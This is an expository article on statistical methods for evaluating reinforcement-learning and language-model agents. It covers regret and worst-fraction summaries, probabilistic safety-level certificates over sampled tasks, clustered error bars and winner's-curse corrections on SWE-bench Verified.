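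The best remedy is to test each known kind of level separately, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. With 256 separating levels and one attempt at each, the standard error of the success rate is at most 0.031. A mixture with 1% separating levels would need about 25,600 levels to include that many. Separate results also let readers choose how much weight to give each kind of level. A mouse that scores 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on separating ones averages 0.99 if 1% of levels are separating, but 0.50 if half are.

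Separate tests require some idea of what the proxy might be. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, sometimes followed by a second such object. To cover many possible proxies, they tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

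For each agent, they fitted one preference score per object to three quarters of the pairs. These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' behavior with unfamiliar objects was mostly systematic. Shape usually mattered more than color, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. A table of choices by pair can reveal such preferences, which an average return on the training mazes hides.

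### Average regret, worst-case regret and the worst fraction

Two mice are tested on a mixture of levels, 1% of which are separating levels. The best possible return on every level is 1. The slow mouse always finds the cheese but takes detours, so it earns 0.98 on every level. The corner mouse earns 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on separating ones.

| Summary | Slow mouse | Corner mouse |
|---|---|---|
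| Mean return | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| IQM | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average regret (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the worst 25% of levels | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of levels | 0.98 | 0 |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Average regret always ranks policies in the same order as mean return on the same levels, because each level's maximum return cancels out when policies are compared. But average regret has a clearer zero point. In Cheese in the Corner, walls make the cheese unreachable in about 7% of levels from the separating generator, so a perfect mouse could average a return of at most about 0.93. Its average regret would be 0, because every policy has zero regret on an unsolvable level.

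Unsolvable levels make the worst-case return as useless here as in XLand. They also harm training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on the levels with the lowest return instead of those with the highest regret, about 80% of the stored levels in Cheese in the Corner were unsolvable for most mixtures, and the policies did poorly even on ordinary levels.

Worst-case regret ignores unsolvable levels, but a random sample can miss the worst level, so even with exact regrets the highest one in the sample is only a lower bound on the worst-case regret. The maximum also tends to rise with sample size, which makes results from test sets of different sizes hard to compare. A deliberate search for bad levels is more likely to find the worst one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) recommended such adversarial testing because standard tests are inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures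 and can create a false sense of safety. But levels chosen because the policy fails on them can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

Worst-case regret can also stop being informative when the policy's observations leave out information it needs. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind the left door in one level and the right door in another, the two levels look identical, and the policy can open only one door. No policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.5. Now add a third level where the prize is in plain view. A policy that collects it every time and one that collects it half the time can both have a worst-case regret of 0.5. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training can stall for this reason, and propose a refined objective that keeps improving the policy on the other levels.

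The mean over the worst fraction of levels is a compromise, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, calculate it as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones in the set.
2. Run the policy for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Pick the levels with the lowest success rates, such as the worst 1%.
4. Run the policy again on those levels and report the new average.

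The training methods compared on a robot-navigation task had similar success rates over all levels. But on the worst levels, a method that trains on levels the robot solves only some of the time did clearly better than the others.

The second run in step 4 reduces the downward bias that noise also caused in AdA's low percentiles. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of 2,000 levels that all have a true success rate of 0.5, with four episodes on each. Ranking and scoring the levels on the same episodes gives the worst 25% an average of 0.19, but new episodes on those levels would average about 0.5. Gilewicz and colleagues run two sets of episodes, rank the levels on one and score them on the other, then swap the sets and repeat.

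Scoring the worst-ranked levels on new episodes can overestimate the success rate on the hardest levels, because some levels rank badly by chance. Suppose a quarter of the levels have a true success rate of 0.25 and the rest have 0.5. If each level is ranked on four episodes, only about half of the quarter ranked worst will be hard levels. That group's average success rate is about 0.12 on the episodes used for ranking and 0.38 on new ones, while the true rate for the hard levels is 0.25. More episodes per level would reduce both errors.

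The comparison also depends on the size of the fraction. If a policy scores 0 on a share $p$ of levels and 1 on the rest, the mean of the worst fraction $f$ is $1-p/f$ whenever $f$ is at least $p$. With failures on 0.1% of levels, the worst 25% average 0.996, which would put the corner mouse ahead of the slow one again. Rutherford and colleagues avoid relying on one choice by plotting the result for a range of fractions. The worst 0.1% of 10,000 levels is ten levels, but 256 levels are too few to estimate the mean of so small a fraction.

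### Regret on unequal reward ranges

Regret measures the shortfall in units of reward, so levels with large ranges still count for more. If returns on level $i$ run from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and the policy's normalised score is $s_i$, then

$$G_i=(u_i-l_i)(1-s_i)$$

For example, a policy that earns 0 on a level with a maximum of 1 has a regret of 1. If it earns 97 on a level with a maximum of 100, its regret there is 3. The worst-case regret is therefore 3, even though the policy is nearly perfect on that level and fails completely on the other. A training method that selects levels with high regret would pick the same wrong level. Theorem 2 also has this limitation, because a guarantee of at most 1 point of regret requires a return of at least 99 on the second level but allows a return of 0 on the first.

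Dividing the regret by the range gives the normalised regret, $1-s_i$. Its average is just 1 minus the mean normalised score, but its maximum occurs at the level where the policy loses the largest share of the return it could have earned.

Both versions require the maximum return. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that nobody can know a level's true regret without an oracle for that maximum, and proposes using the highest return achieved on the level so far in training instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar estimate, and it failed in Keys and Chests.

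The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so unequal ranges don't explain the failure. Separating levels have only three chests, which makes high returns harder to reach by luck, so the estimated maximum on those levels was probably too low. Suppose the mouse has never opened more than one chest on a separating level and still opens one each time. Ignoring the discount, its true regret is 2 but its estimated regret is 0. On an ordinary level where it once opened three chests and now averages 2.5, the estimate is 0.5. The method would train on the ordinary level, although the separating level has four times the true regret.

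ACCEL appears to have suffered more than PLR⊥ because it also made copies of the wrongly chosen levels. It did well when the researchers used exact maxima, which they found by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests on each level. Rutherford and colleagues found a related problem in robot navigation. Two common estimates of regret mainly tracked the success rate, so much of the training time went to levels the robot had already mastered.

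An error in a level's estimated maximum return cancels out of the difference between two policies' average raw regret, but it can change which level has the highest regret. With estimates like the one in Keys and Chests, the levels where a policy fails worst could appear solved.

Even exact regret doesn't show whether a policy does harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing a policy's expected return with the expected return if nobody deploys an agent. In the paper's example gridworld, people gradually improve the situation on their own, which gives an expected return of about 7.8, and no policy can exceed 10. A policy with an expected return of 8 has some regret but is better than no agent, while one with 7 makes things worse.

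To measure how much worse, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the expected return of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. This return is 0 in the gridworld, and a policy that returns 3.9 is halfway between the two reference points. In the cheese mazes, a mouse that never moves earns 0, as does a corner-seeking mouse on a separating level. The corner-seeking mouse has the highest possible regret there but does no harm by this standard.

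## Sampled control tasks: a guarantee for the next task

A random sample of tasks can support a claim that a policy falls short of a chosen return on at most a certain share of tasks. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a guarantee for a single finished policy. They bound the probability that the policy reaches the chosen return on a new task from the same distribution, instead of estimating its average return. This is weaker than a worst-case guarantee, which a random sample can't establish because the worst task may not be in it.

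They call this probability the safety level. For a threshold $B$, it is

$$S(B)=\Pr_{\tau}\big[J_\tau\ge B\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a new task and $J_\tau$ is the policy's expected return on it. In their smallest example, an agent has to take five steps to reach a goal, and each step ends the episode with probability $p$. Tasks differ only in $p$, and the success rate on a task is $(1-p)^5$. With a threshold of 0.8, the policy is good enough on tasks where $p$ is at most 4.4%, so $S(0.8)$ is the share of tasks with a $p$ that low. Despite its name, the safety level has nothing to do with harm unless the return measures harm.

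The guarantee contains two probabilities. A typical result might be that, with 99% confidence, the policy is good enough on at least 94% of the task distribution. The 99% confidence applies to the procedure that produces the 94% figure. If many researchers each drew their own tasks and rollouts, at most 1% of them would get a certificate that is too optimistic.

### When performance on each task is known exactly

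Suppose that someone draws 250 tasks, knows the policy's expected return on each one, and finds that all 250 reach the threshold. If the policy really failed on a share $\varepsilon$ of tasks, the probability of seeing no failures would be $(1-\varepsilon)^{250}$. For 99% confidence, find the $\varepsilon$ that makes this probability 1%:

$$\varepsilon = 1-0.01^{1/250}\approx 1.8\%$$

So at most about 1.8% of new tasks fail. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

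Solving for the number of tasks gives $n=\ln(0.01)/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the policy has to pass about 4,600 tasks without a failure. A guarantee is still possible after a few failures, but it is weaker. With one failure in 250 tasks the limit is 2.6%, and with five it is 5.2%.

### A lower bound for each task

Researchers rarely know the expected return exactly, so they estimate it from rollouts. Schnitzer and colleagues compute a lower confidence bound $L_i$ for each sampled task. The probability that $L_i$ is above the true expected return is at most $\beta$, which they set to 0.0001.

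If each rollout is a success or a failure, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $s$ successes in $m$ rollouts, the bound is the success rate at which the probability of getting $s$ or more successes is $\beta$. When every rollout succeeds, it equals $\beta^{1/m}$, which is 0.40 for ten rollouts, 0.91 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000.

Ten rollouts per task are therefore of little use here. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, uses ten episodes per task, and its developers warn that the ordinary 95% margin for one task is about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. They recommend at least 100 episodes for conclusions about single tasks.

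For returns between $a$ and $b$, the simplest lower bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$L=\hat J-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\hat J$ is the average return over the $m$ rollouts. The formula allows for the most variable returns possible within the range. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ instead, at the cost of an extra term:

$$L=\hat J-\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2c}{m}}-\frac{7c\,(b-a)}{3(m-1)},\qquad c=\ln\frac{2}{\beta}$$

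Suppose returns can range from 0 to 1,000 but have a standard deviation of 50. With $\beta=0.0001$, the two methods subtract the following amounts from the average return.

| Rollouts | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 215 | 256 |
| 300 | 124 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 30 |

Schnitzer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. The empirical Bernstein method tended to be best with many rollouts, while a third method, which uses the whole distribution of observed returns, was often best with few.

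### Combining the two layers of error

The next step is to count the tasks whose lower bound is below the threshold. Call this number $k$. Some of these tasks may be fine in reality, but the rollouts weren't enough to establish it. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the share of failing tasks is then the solution of

$$\sum_{i=K}^{n-k}\binom{n-k}{i}(1-\beta)^i\beta^{\,n-k-i}-\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{n+1}\Big)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-K}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}$$

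The symbols are:

- $n$ is the number of sampled tasks, so $n-k$ is the number whose lower bound reaches the threshold.
- $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the final guarantee is wrong, 0.01 for 99% confidence.
- $K$ is the number of those $n-k$ lower bounds that have to be correct for the argument to work.

The sum on the left is the probability that at least $K$ of the $n-k$ lower bounds are correct. After the subtraction, the left side is the error allowance $\delta/(n+1)$ minus the probability that fewer than $K$ are correct. The right side is the probability that $n$ sampled tasks include at most $n-K$ real failures when the true share of failing tasks is $\varepsilon$. The software tries every possible $K$ and keeps the smallest $\varepsilon$. Dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ accounts for that search.

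When all 250 tasks pass, the error allowance is 0.01/251, or 0.00004. If the lower bounds could never be wrong, the equation would reduce to $(1-\varepsilon)^{250}=0.00004$, which gives $\varepsilon=4.0\%$. But with $\beta=0.0001$, there is a 2.5% chance that at least one of the 250 bounds is wrong, far more than the allowance. The best choice is $K=248$, which allows for two wrong bounds and gives $\varepsilon=5.9\%$.

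Most of the increase from 1.8% to 5.9% comes from the method of proof and isn't an unavoidable cost of rollout noise. A shorter argument starts from $q$, the probability that the lower bound on a new task reaches the threshold. This happens either because the policy is good enough there, which has probability $S$, or because the lower bound is wrong on a task where it isn't, which has probability at most $\beta(1-S)$. Therefore $q\le S+\beta(1-S)$, which rearranges to

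$$1-S\le\frac{1-q}{1-\beta}$$

The sampled tasks are independent, so the formula for exactly known performance applies directly to $1-q$. If all 250 lower bounds reach the threshold, $1-q$ is at most 1.8% with 99% confidence. Dividing this bound by 0.9999 hardly changes it.

With this argument, $\beta$ can also be much larger. At $\beta=0.05$ the limit is still only 1.9%, and each task becomes easier to pass. To show that the success rate on a task is at least 80%, the policy needs 94 successes in 100 rollouts when $\beta$ is 0.0001, but only 87 when it is 0.05.

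The larger problem with rollout noise is that it causes good tasks to be counted in $k$. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 90% on every task and the threshold is 80%. With 100 rollouts per task and $\beta=0.0001$, the policy would get the required 94 successes on only about 12% of tasks, so the certificate would be nearly useless even though the true safety level is 1. With 1,000 rollouts, the policy would need to succeed in about 85% of them, which it would almost always do.

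### Bridges, robots and coloured zones

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their method in four environments, using 99% confidence throughout.

| Environment | What differs between tasks | Measure | Tasks × rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeWorld | How slippery two bridges are | Success | 200 × 1,000 |
| Cheetah and Walker | Mass and size of a simulated robot | Return from 0 to 1,000 | 50 × 100, 100 × 300, 200 × 1,000 |
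| Zones | Which coloured zones to reach or avoid, and in what order | Success | 50 × 100, 100 × 300, 200 × 1,000 |

In BridgeWorld, they compared two fixed policies on a grid. One always takes the left bridge, where the chance of slipping on each step is 20% to 30%. The other takes a longer route over the right bridge, where the chance of slipping is 0% to 20%. The certificates correctly gave the second policy the higher safety level. In the other environments, they trained a general policy with PPO and gave it a description of each task, such as the robot's mass.

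For comparison, Schnitzer and colleagues estimated the true safety levels from ten million trajectories per environment, at least 50 times as many as any certificate used. Every certified level was below the corresponding estimate. The researchers report that the certified levels followed the estimates closely, especially where the safety level was high.

The equation limits the certified level even when every task passes, and the limit depends on the number of tasks. With the study's settings, the limit is about 80% for 50 tasks, 88% for 100 and 93% for 200. If a policy meets an easy threshold on every possible task, the certificate from 50 tasks is therefore at least 20 percentage points too low.

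The experiments only weakly test the 99% confidence level, because Schnitzer and colleagues repeated the sampling just ten times for each setting. A method that was wrong 10% of the time would still have a 35% chance of making no errors in ten independent repetitions. The confidence level therefore rests on the proof, and the experiments mainly show how conservative the bounds are.

### Why more rollouts can't replace more tasks

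Rollouts provide information only about the tasks they are played on. If a policy fails on 8.8% of tasks, a sample of 50 tasks has a 1% chance of including none that it fails on, since $0.912^{50}=0.01$. Even a million rollouts on each task in such a sample would provide no information about the failures, so no method could use them to bring the limit below 8.8% at 99% confidence. The maze levels that were absent from a test sample posed the same problem.

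| Tasks, all passing | Limit with exact performance | Limit from the theorem, $\beta=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 11.8% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.9% |

With 200,000 rollouts, a researcher could run 4,000 on each of 50 tasks or 200 on each of 1,000. If the policy is well above the threshold on every task, the second plan makes the theorem's limit about a tenth as high, but 200 rollouts may be too few for most tasks to pass if the policy is only just above it. A pilot study on separate tasks would show how far the policy is above the threshold.

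The limit stays above zero however many tasks are sampled. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (2026) notes that finitely many evaluations can't give a useful bound for every task without further assumptions, such as a cap on how quickly performance can change between similar tasks.

### How this differs from a bootstrap interval

A bootstrap interval for the mean estimates the average success rate, which doesn't determine the safety level. A mean of 0.90 could come from a success rate of 0.90 on every task, or from 1.0 on half the tasks and 0.80 on the rest. If the threshold is 0.81, the safety level is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The safety level doesn't determine the mean either. If at least 94% of tasks have a success rate of 0.80 or more, the mean is at least 0.75, but it could be close to 1.

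The two methods also differ when all 250 tasks pass. A bootstrap interval for the share of passing tasks then shrinks to a single point, as it did in the mazes, while the Clopper–Pearson limit still allows for a failure rate of up to 1.8%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same collapse in intervals based on the normal distribution. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

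A certificate has to be reliable at whatever the true failure rate is, including rates close to zero, and Clopper–Pearson intervals guarantee this. Bowyer and colleagues consider these intervals wider than necessary and prefer Wilson or Bayesian ones, but they measured coverage across many possible true accuracies. The extra width is reasonable for a safety claim, though perhaps not for an ordinary benchmark.

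Guarantees that hold for any sample size are also possible for means. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to construct a confidence interval with this guarantee for a robot's average score over randomly drawn environments. Such an interval would suit someone who cares about total output, but a bound on the safety level is more useful to someone who needs the policy to work on one new task.

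### The next task or the next episode

A policy that succeeds in 90% of episodes on every task has the same overall success rate as one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the others. With a threshold of 0.8, the first has a safety level of 1 and the second 0.9. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that a bound on expected return is appropriate when a policy will work on the same task for a long time and occasional failures are tolerable, as with a robot in a new warehouse. If a single failure is unacceptable, as in some medical decisions, the probability of success in the next episode matters more.

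A bound on that probability needs only one layer, because each episode's outcome is observed directly. But the bound requires independent pairs, each consisting of a newly sampled task and one rollout on it. A thousand rollouts on each of 250 tasks provide only 250 such pairs, and treating all 250,000 outcomes as independent would make the bound far too tight.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses single-episode bounds to help buyers test policies whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. An episode fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. Counting both as failures prevents a policy from looking safe merely because it ends every episode immediately. A buyer accepts the policy only if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its failure rate is low enough. For a maximum failure rate of 5% and 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough.

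Each of these certificates applies to one environment with a fixed level of noise in the policy's observations and actions. GS and colleagues repeat the test over a grid of noise levels to map where the policy is reliable. A joint claim about 100 levels at 90% confidence would need about 99.9% confidence for each level. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of a robot's performance from a small number of rollouts, but it also covers one environment at a time, so neither method alone extends to new environments.

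### Earlier bounds on the share of failing tasks

Earlier work avoided one source of error by assuming that each sampled task is known exactly. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) draws random parameters for a model and bounds the probability that the resulting model meets a requirement. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states or parameters, but tight bounds required several thousand samples. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) develops learning algorithms with guarantees for unseen tasks. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, that analysis also assumes that performance on each task is known exactly.

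Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, handled both layers for environments with a finite number of states. They used trajectories to estimate a range for every transition probability, then calculated the policy's worst performance within those ranges. They took the lowest result across all the test environments as the guaranteed performance. With 300 test environments, they could guarantee that the policy would perform below this level in at most 2.7% of new environments. The measured share was between 0.2% and 0.5%.

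That gap comes mostly from demanding high confidence. On average, 1 in 301 new environments, or 0.33%, falls below the lowest of 300 random ones. But an unlucky sample can miss a larger group of bad environments, and a 99% guarantee has to allow for that. Even if performance in each sampled environment were known exactly, the upper limit on that share would be 1.5%.

The 2026 method works directly with returns, so it doesn't need a model of the environment and can handle continuous movement. On BridgeWorld, it gave tighter bounds than the 2024 method for the same number of tasks and rollouts. The difference was greater on a larger grid, where the 2024 method has to divide its error allowance among more transitions.

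### What the guarantee assumes

The tasks have to be independent draws from the distribution. If 250 tasks consist of ten variants of each of 25 designs, the safe approach is to count designs. Even if all 25 designs pass and their performance is known exactly, the limit rises from 1.8% to 17%. The tasks also have to be new. If the researchers trained the policy on them, or used them to pick the best version, the policy will probably do better on them than on future tasks.

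The guarantee covers one fixed policy, so a retrained policy has to be certified again. Schnitzer and colleagues' ten repetitions used new tasks and rollouts, so the bands around their curves don't include variation between training runs. A claim about the training method would need many training runs, since each run gives only one of the policies the method can produce. Even if ten runs all produced policies known to be good enough, the 99% upper confidence bound on the method's failure rate would be 37%.

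A change in the task distribution can also invalidate the guarantee. If no kind of task becomes more than three times as common, a limit of 5.9% rises to at most 17.6%. The guarantee does not cover tasks that the original distribution never produced. Such changes are likely in the step from simulation to the real world, which Schnitzer and colleagues leave to future work.

The theorem applies to one threshold chosen in advance. The paper's graphs show certified levels for many thresholds, but the 99% confidence applies to each point separately. Choosing the most impressive point after seeing the graphs would make the claim less reliable than 99% confidence implies.

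A single threshold is also harder to reach on some tasks than on others when reward ranges differ. With a threshold of 400, every policy would fail an XLand task with a maximum of 300. All the Cheetah tasks have the same nominal limit of 1,000, but a heavy robot may be unable to run as fast as a light one, so a return below the threshold may be due more to the robot's body than to the policy.

The method works equally well with normalised scores, so a threshold of 0.8 can mean 80% of the achievable return on every task. Normalising requires an estimate of each task's maximum return. Overestimating the maximum makes the certificate conservative, but underestimating it can let a policy pass tasks on which it is not good enough, and the 99% confidence does not account for that error.

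## Language-model agents: repeated attempts, related tasks and leaderboards

Reinforcement learning can also train language models to act in games or repair software by writing text. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) rebuilt hundreds of familiar games so that a language model can read each screen as a grid of characters. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 100 of these games. For comparison, they trained one copy of the model on 100 maths problems and another on 100 coding problems.

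All the models then attempted 3,100 new problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of problem generators. With three attempts per problem, the game-trained policy was right 63.48% of the time and the maths-trained policy 62.29%. The lead of 1.19 percentage points has a paired 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02.

### Keeping a problem's attempts together

The problems come from 31 generators, 100 from each. To compute the interval, Creus Castanyer and colleagues drew 100 problems with replacement within each generator, keeping every attempt by both policies at each drawn problem. They repeated this 10,000 times.

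Resampling individual attempts would treat three attempts at one problem as three separate problems. Suppose a model makes three attempts at each of four problems, always solving two of them and always failing the other two. Treating the 12 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.15, while using the four problem averages gives 0.29.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for language-model tests with related questions. Let $d_i$ be the difference between two models' scores on question $i$, and let $\bar d$ be the average over all $n$ questions. If the questions fall into clusters $c$, the standard error of $\bar d$ is

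$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Deviations are summed within each cluster before being squared, so those in the same direction add up and opposite ones cancel. The same method works for a single model's score. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when the questions are treated as independent. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering raised the standard error by only about 10%.

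More attempts per question reduce the noise only up to a point. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller calculates that two attempts cut the variance of the average by a third compared with one attempt, and four cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature to make its answers less random. In an example with true-or-false questions, removing the randomness makes every success probability 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra attempts cannot reduce that variance.

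Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages over many questions. *evalci* (2026) provides software for paired and clustered comparisons, and its developers stress that its statistical methods are decades old.

None of these methods can make up for a very small test. One maths contest in the GlyphBench study had 15 problems with four attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 90% to 93.3%, and the interval for the gain was 0 to 10 points. The bootstrap gives exactly this interval if the two policies' success counts differ on only one problem, where the better policy succeeded two more times.

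### One checkpoint per training method

Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that their intervals cover the uncertainty in testing one checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model), not the variation between training runs. They trained only once per method, so the results are good evidence that this game-trained checkpoint beats this maths-trained one on these kinds of problem, but much weaker evidence that training on games is better than training on maths.

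How much weaker depends on how much accuracy would vary across repeated training runs. A single run per method isn't enough to measure this variation, but we can calculate how much of it would make each interval include zero.

| Game-trained policy compared with | Lead, in points | Published 95% interval | Standard deviation between runs that would bring the interval to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths-trained policy | 1.19 | 0.38 to 2.02 | 0.3 points |
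| Code-trained policy | 4.51 | 3.62 to 5.40 | 1.6 points |
| Original model | 7.44 | 6.55 to 8.34 | 3.8 points |

The last row allows more variation because only one of the two models went through the new training. The gain over the original model is probably real, but the lead over maths would be secure only if training were very repeatable. A different choice of 100 maths problems could also have changed the result.

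The lead over the maths-trained policy also depends on the limit on answer length. The figures above are for a limit of about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer. The maths-trained policy led at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the comparison was inconclusive at 16,000.

### The winner's curse on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software issues. It has 500 issues from 12 code repositories, and a repair succeeds if it passes the benchmark's tests. According to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), 46% of the issues come from a single repository, the web framework Django.

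The top entry on a leaderboard is usually there partly through luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. This bias, called the winner's curse, also inflates the best score from several training runs. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of the bias for a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries, where two entries tied for first with 79.2% of the issues solved.

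1. Draw 268 issues at random with replacement, and take every entry's result on each of them.
2. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn issues.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn issues and subtract its score on all 500.
4. Average this excess over 5,000 draws and multiply it by $\sqrt{268/500}$, or 0.73, because scores on 268 issues are noisier than scores on 500.

Drawing fewer than 500 issues matters because a full-size bootstrap treats small score gaps caused by luck too much like real differences in ability. In simulations with known abilities, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this bias to 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 for full-size draws. The typical size of the error fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes most of the average bias but not the luck in a particular result.

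On the real leaderboard, the correction for first place was 1.12 points. Xu and colleagues subtract 0.90 points from each of the two tied top scores, presumably because those scores share the corrections for first and second place. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

Smaller benchmarks have larger corrections. The top scores on two benchmarks with 50 tasks each needed corrections of 3.07 and 3.86 points. Halving the expected bias takes roughly four times as many tasks.

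### Resampling issues or repositories

The procedure above treats the issues as independent, although issues from one repository share a codebase. Xu and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives.

| Scheme | What varies between draws | Claim it suits | Correction for first place | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Issues, regardless of repository | New issues from the same overall mixture | 1.12 points | 13 |
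| Stratified | Issues within each repository | New issues from the same 12 repositories in the same proportions | 1.20 points | 12 |
| Clustered | All of a repository's results together | Issues from other repositories | 1.16 points | 4 |

The leading tier is meant to contain the entries that can't be clearly separated from the leader on the benchmark. Each entry gets an interval that covers at least 80% of its ranks across the draws. Entries join the tier in leaderboard order as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank. With 99% intervals instead of 80%, the pooled tier grows from 13 entries to 29.

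The tier shrank to four under clustering, although clustering might be expected to make the ranking less certain and the tier larger. Part of the reason is a difference in sample size that is unrelated to repositories. Pooled rankings come from draws of 268 issues, and the factor of 0.73 adjusts the score correction but not the ranks. The clustered scheme keeps all 500 issues and shifts each repository's results by a random multiple of their deviation from the overall average, so its rankings start out less noisy.

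The dominance of Django reduces the noise further. Because Django's issues make up 46% of the overall average, their own average can't be very far from it. If $p_g$ is repository $g$'s share of the issues, and issues in the same repository are no more alike than any others, the clustered scheme's expected variance is only

$$1-\sum_g p_g^2$$

of the correct variance for 500 issues. With one share of 0.46 and 11 others, this is at most 0.76. Together with the difference in draw size, it would make the clustered scores at least 36% less variable than the pooled ones, even if repositories made no difference.

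Differences between repositories probably matter too. If one agent does better than another on some Django issues and worse on others, these differences cancel when a draw takes the repository as a whole, but not when it takes issues individually. The first three entries took first place in 93.5% of clustered draws and 85.9% of pooled ones. Repeating the pooled scheme with draws of 500 issues would show how much of the drop from 13 entries to four comes from draw size alone.

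Twelve clusters are too few for much confidence in the smaller tier. Their sizes are so unequal that they provide no more information about differences between repositories than roughly four equal-sized clusters would. Xu and colleagues call the clustered analysis a stress test because their proof assumes independent tasks. The correction of 1.1 to 1.2 points looks fairly stable, but the four-entry tier isn't good evidence that only four agents are in contention.

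Adding repositories would support a claim about unfamiliar codebases much better than adding Django issues would. If scores on issues in the same repository had a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect would reduce the 500 issues to the equivalent of at most about 72 independent ones.

### What pass-or-fail scoring discards

SWE-bench Verified scores every repair as 1 or 0, so no issue can dominate the average because of its reward scale. GlyphBench's standard games use rewards designed to keep every return between −1 and 1. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that shared limits don't equalise difficulty or room for improvement. After training on 100 games, for example, their policy still averaged below zero on the Procgen games.

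When performance is a matter of degree, pass-or-fail scoring means choosing a pass mark instead of a reward range. Suppose one policy earns 60% of the available reward on every task, while another earns 100% on half the tasks and 40% on the rest. The second policy passes half the tasks whether the pass mark is 50% or 70%, but the first passes every task at 50% and none at 70%.

Pass-or-fail scoring also ignores near misses and gives a one-line fix the same weight as a difficult redesign. It can be noisier too, because pass-or-fail scores have the highest variance possible for scores between 0 and 1 with a given mean. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the pass-or-fail formula for confidence intervals even on tests with partial credit, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

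Repeated attempts at each task give more detail about an agent's performance, but the results can be combined in several ways. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never the others, while a second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 50%. The first solves 50% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and the second solves 87.5%. If a task counts only when all four of four attempts succeed, the first scores 50% and the second about 6%.

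This choice affected the GlyphBench comparison. The game-trained policy had the higher average accuracy, but the maths-trained policy solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts (74.74% against 74.19%). The interval for that difference includes zero.

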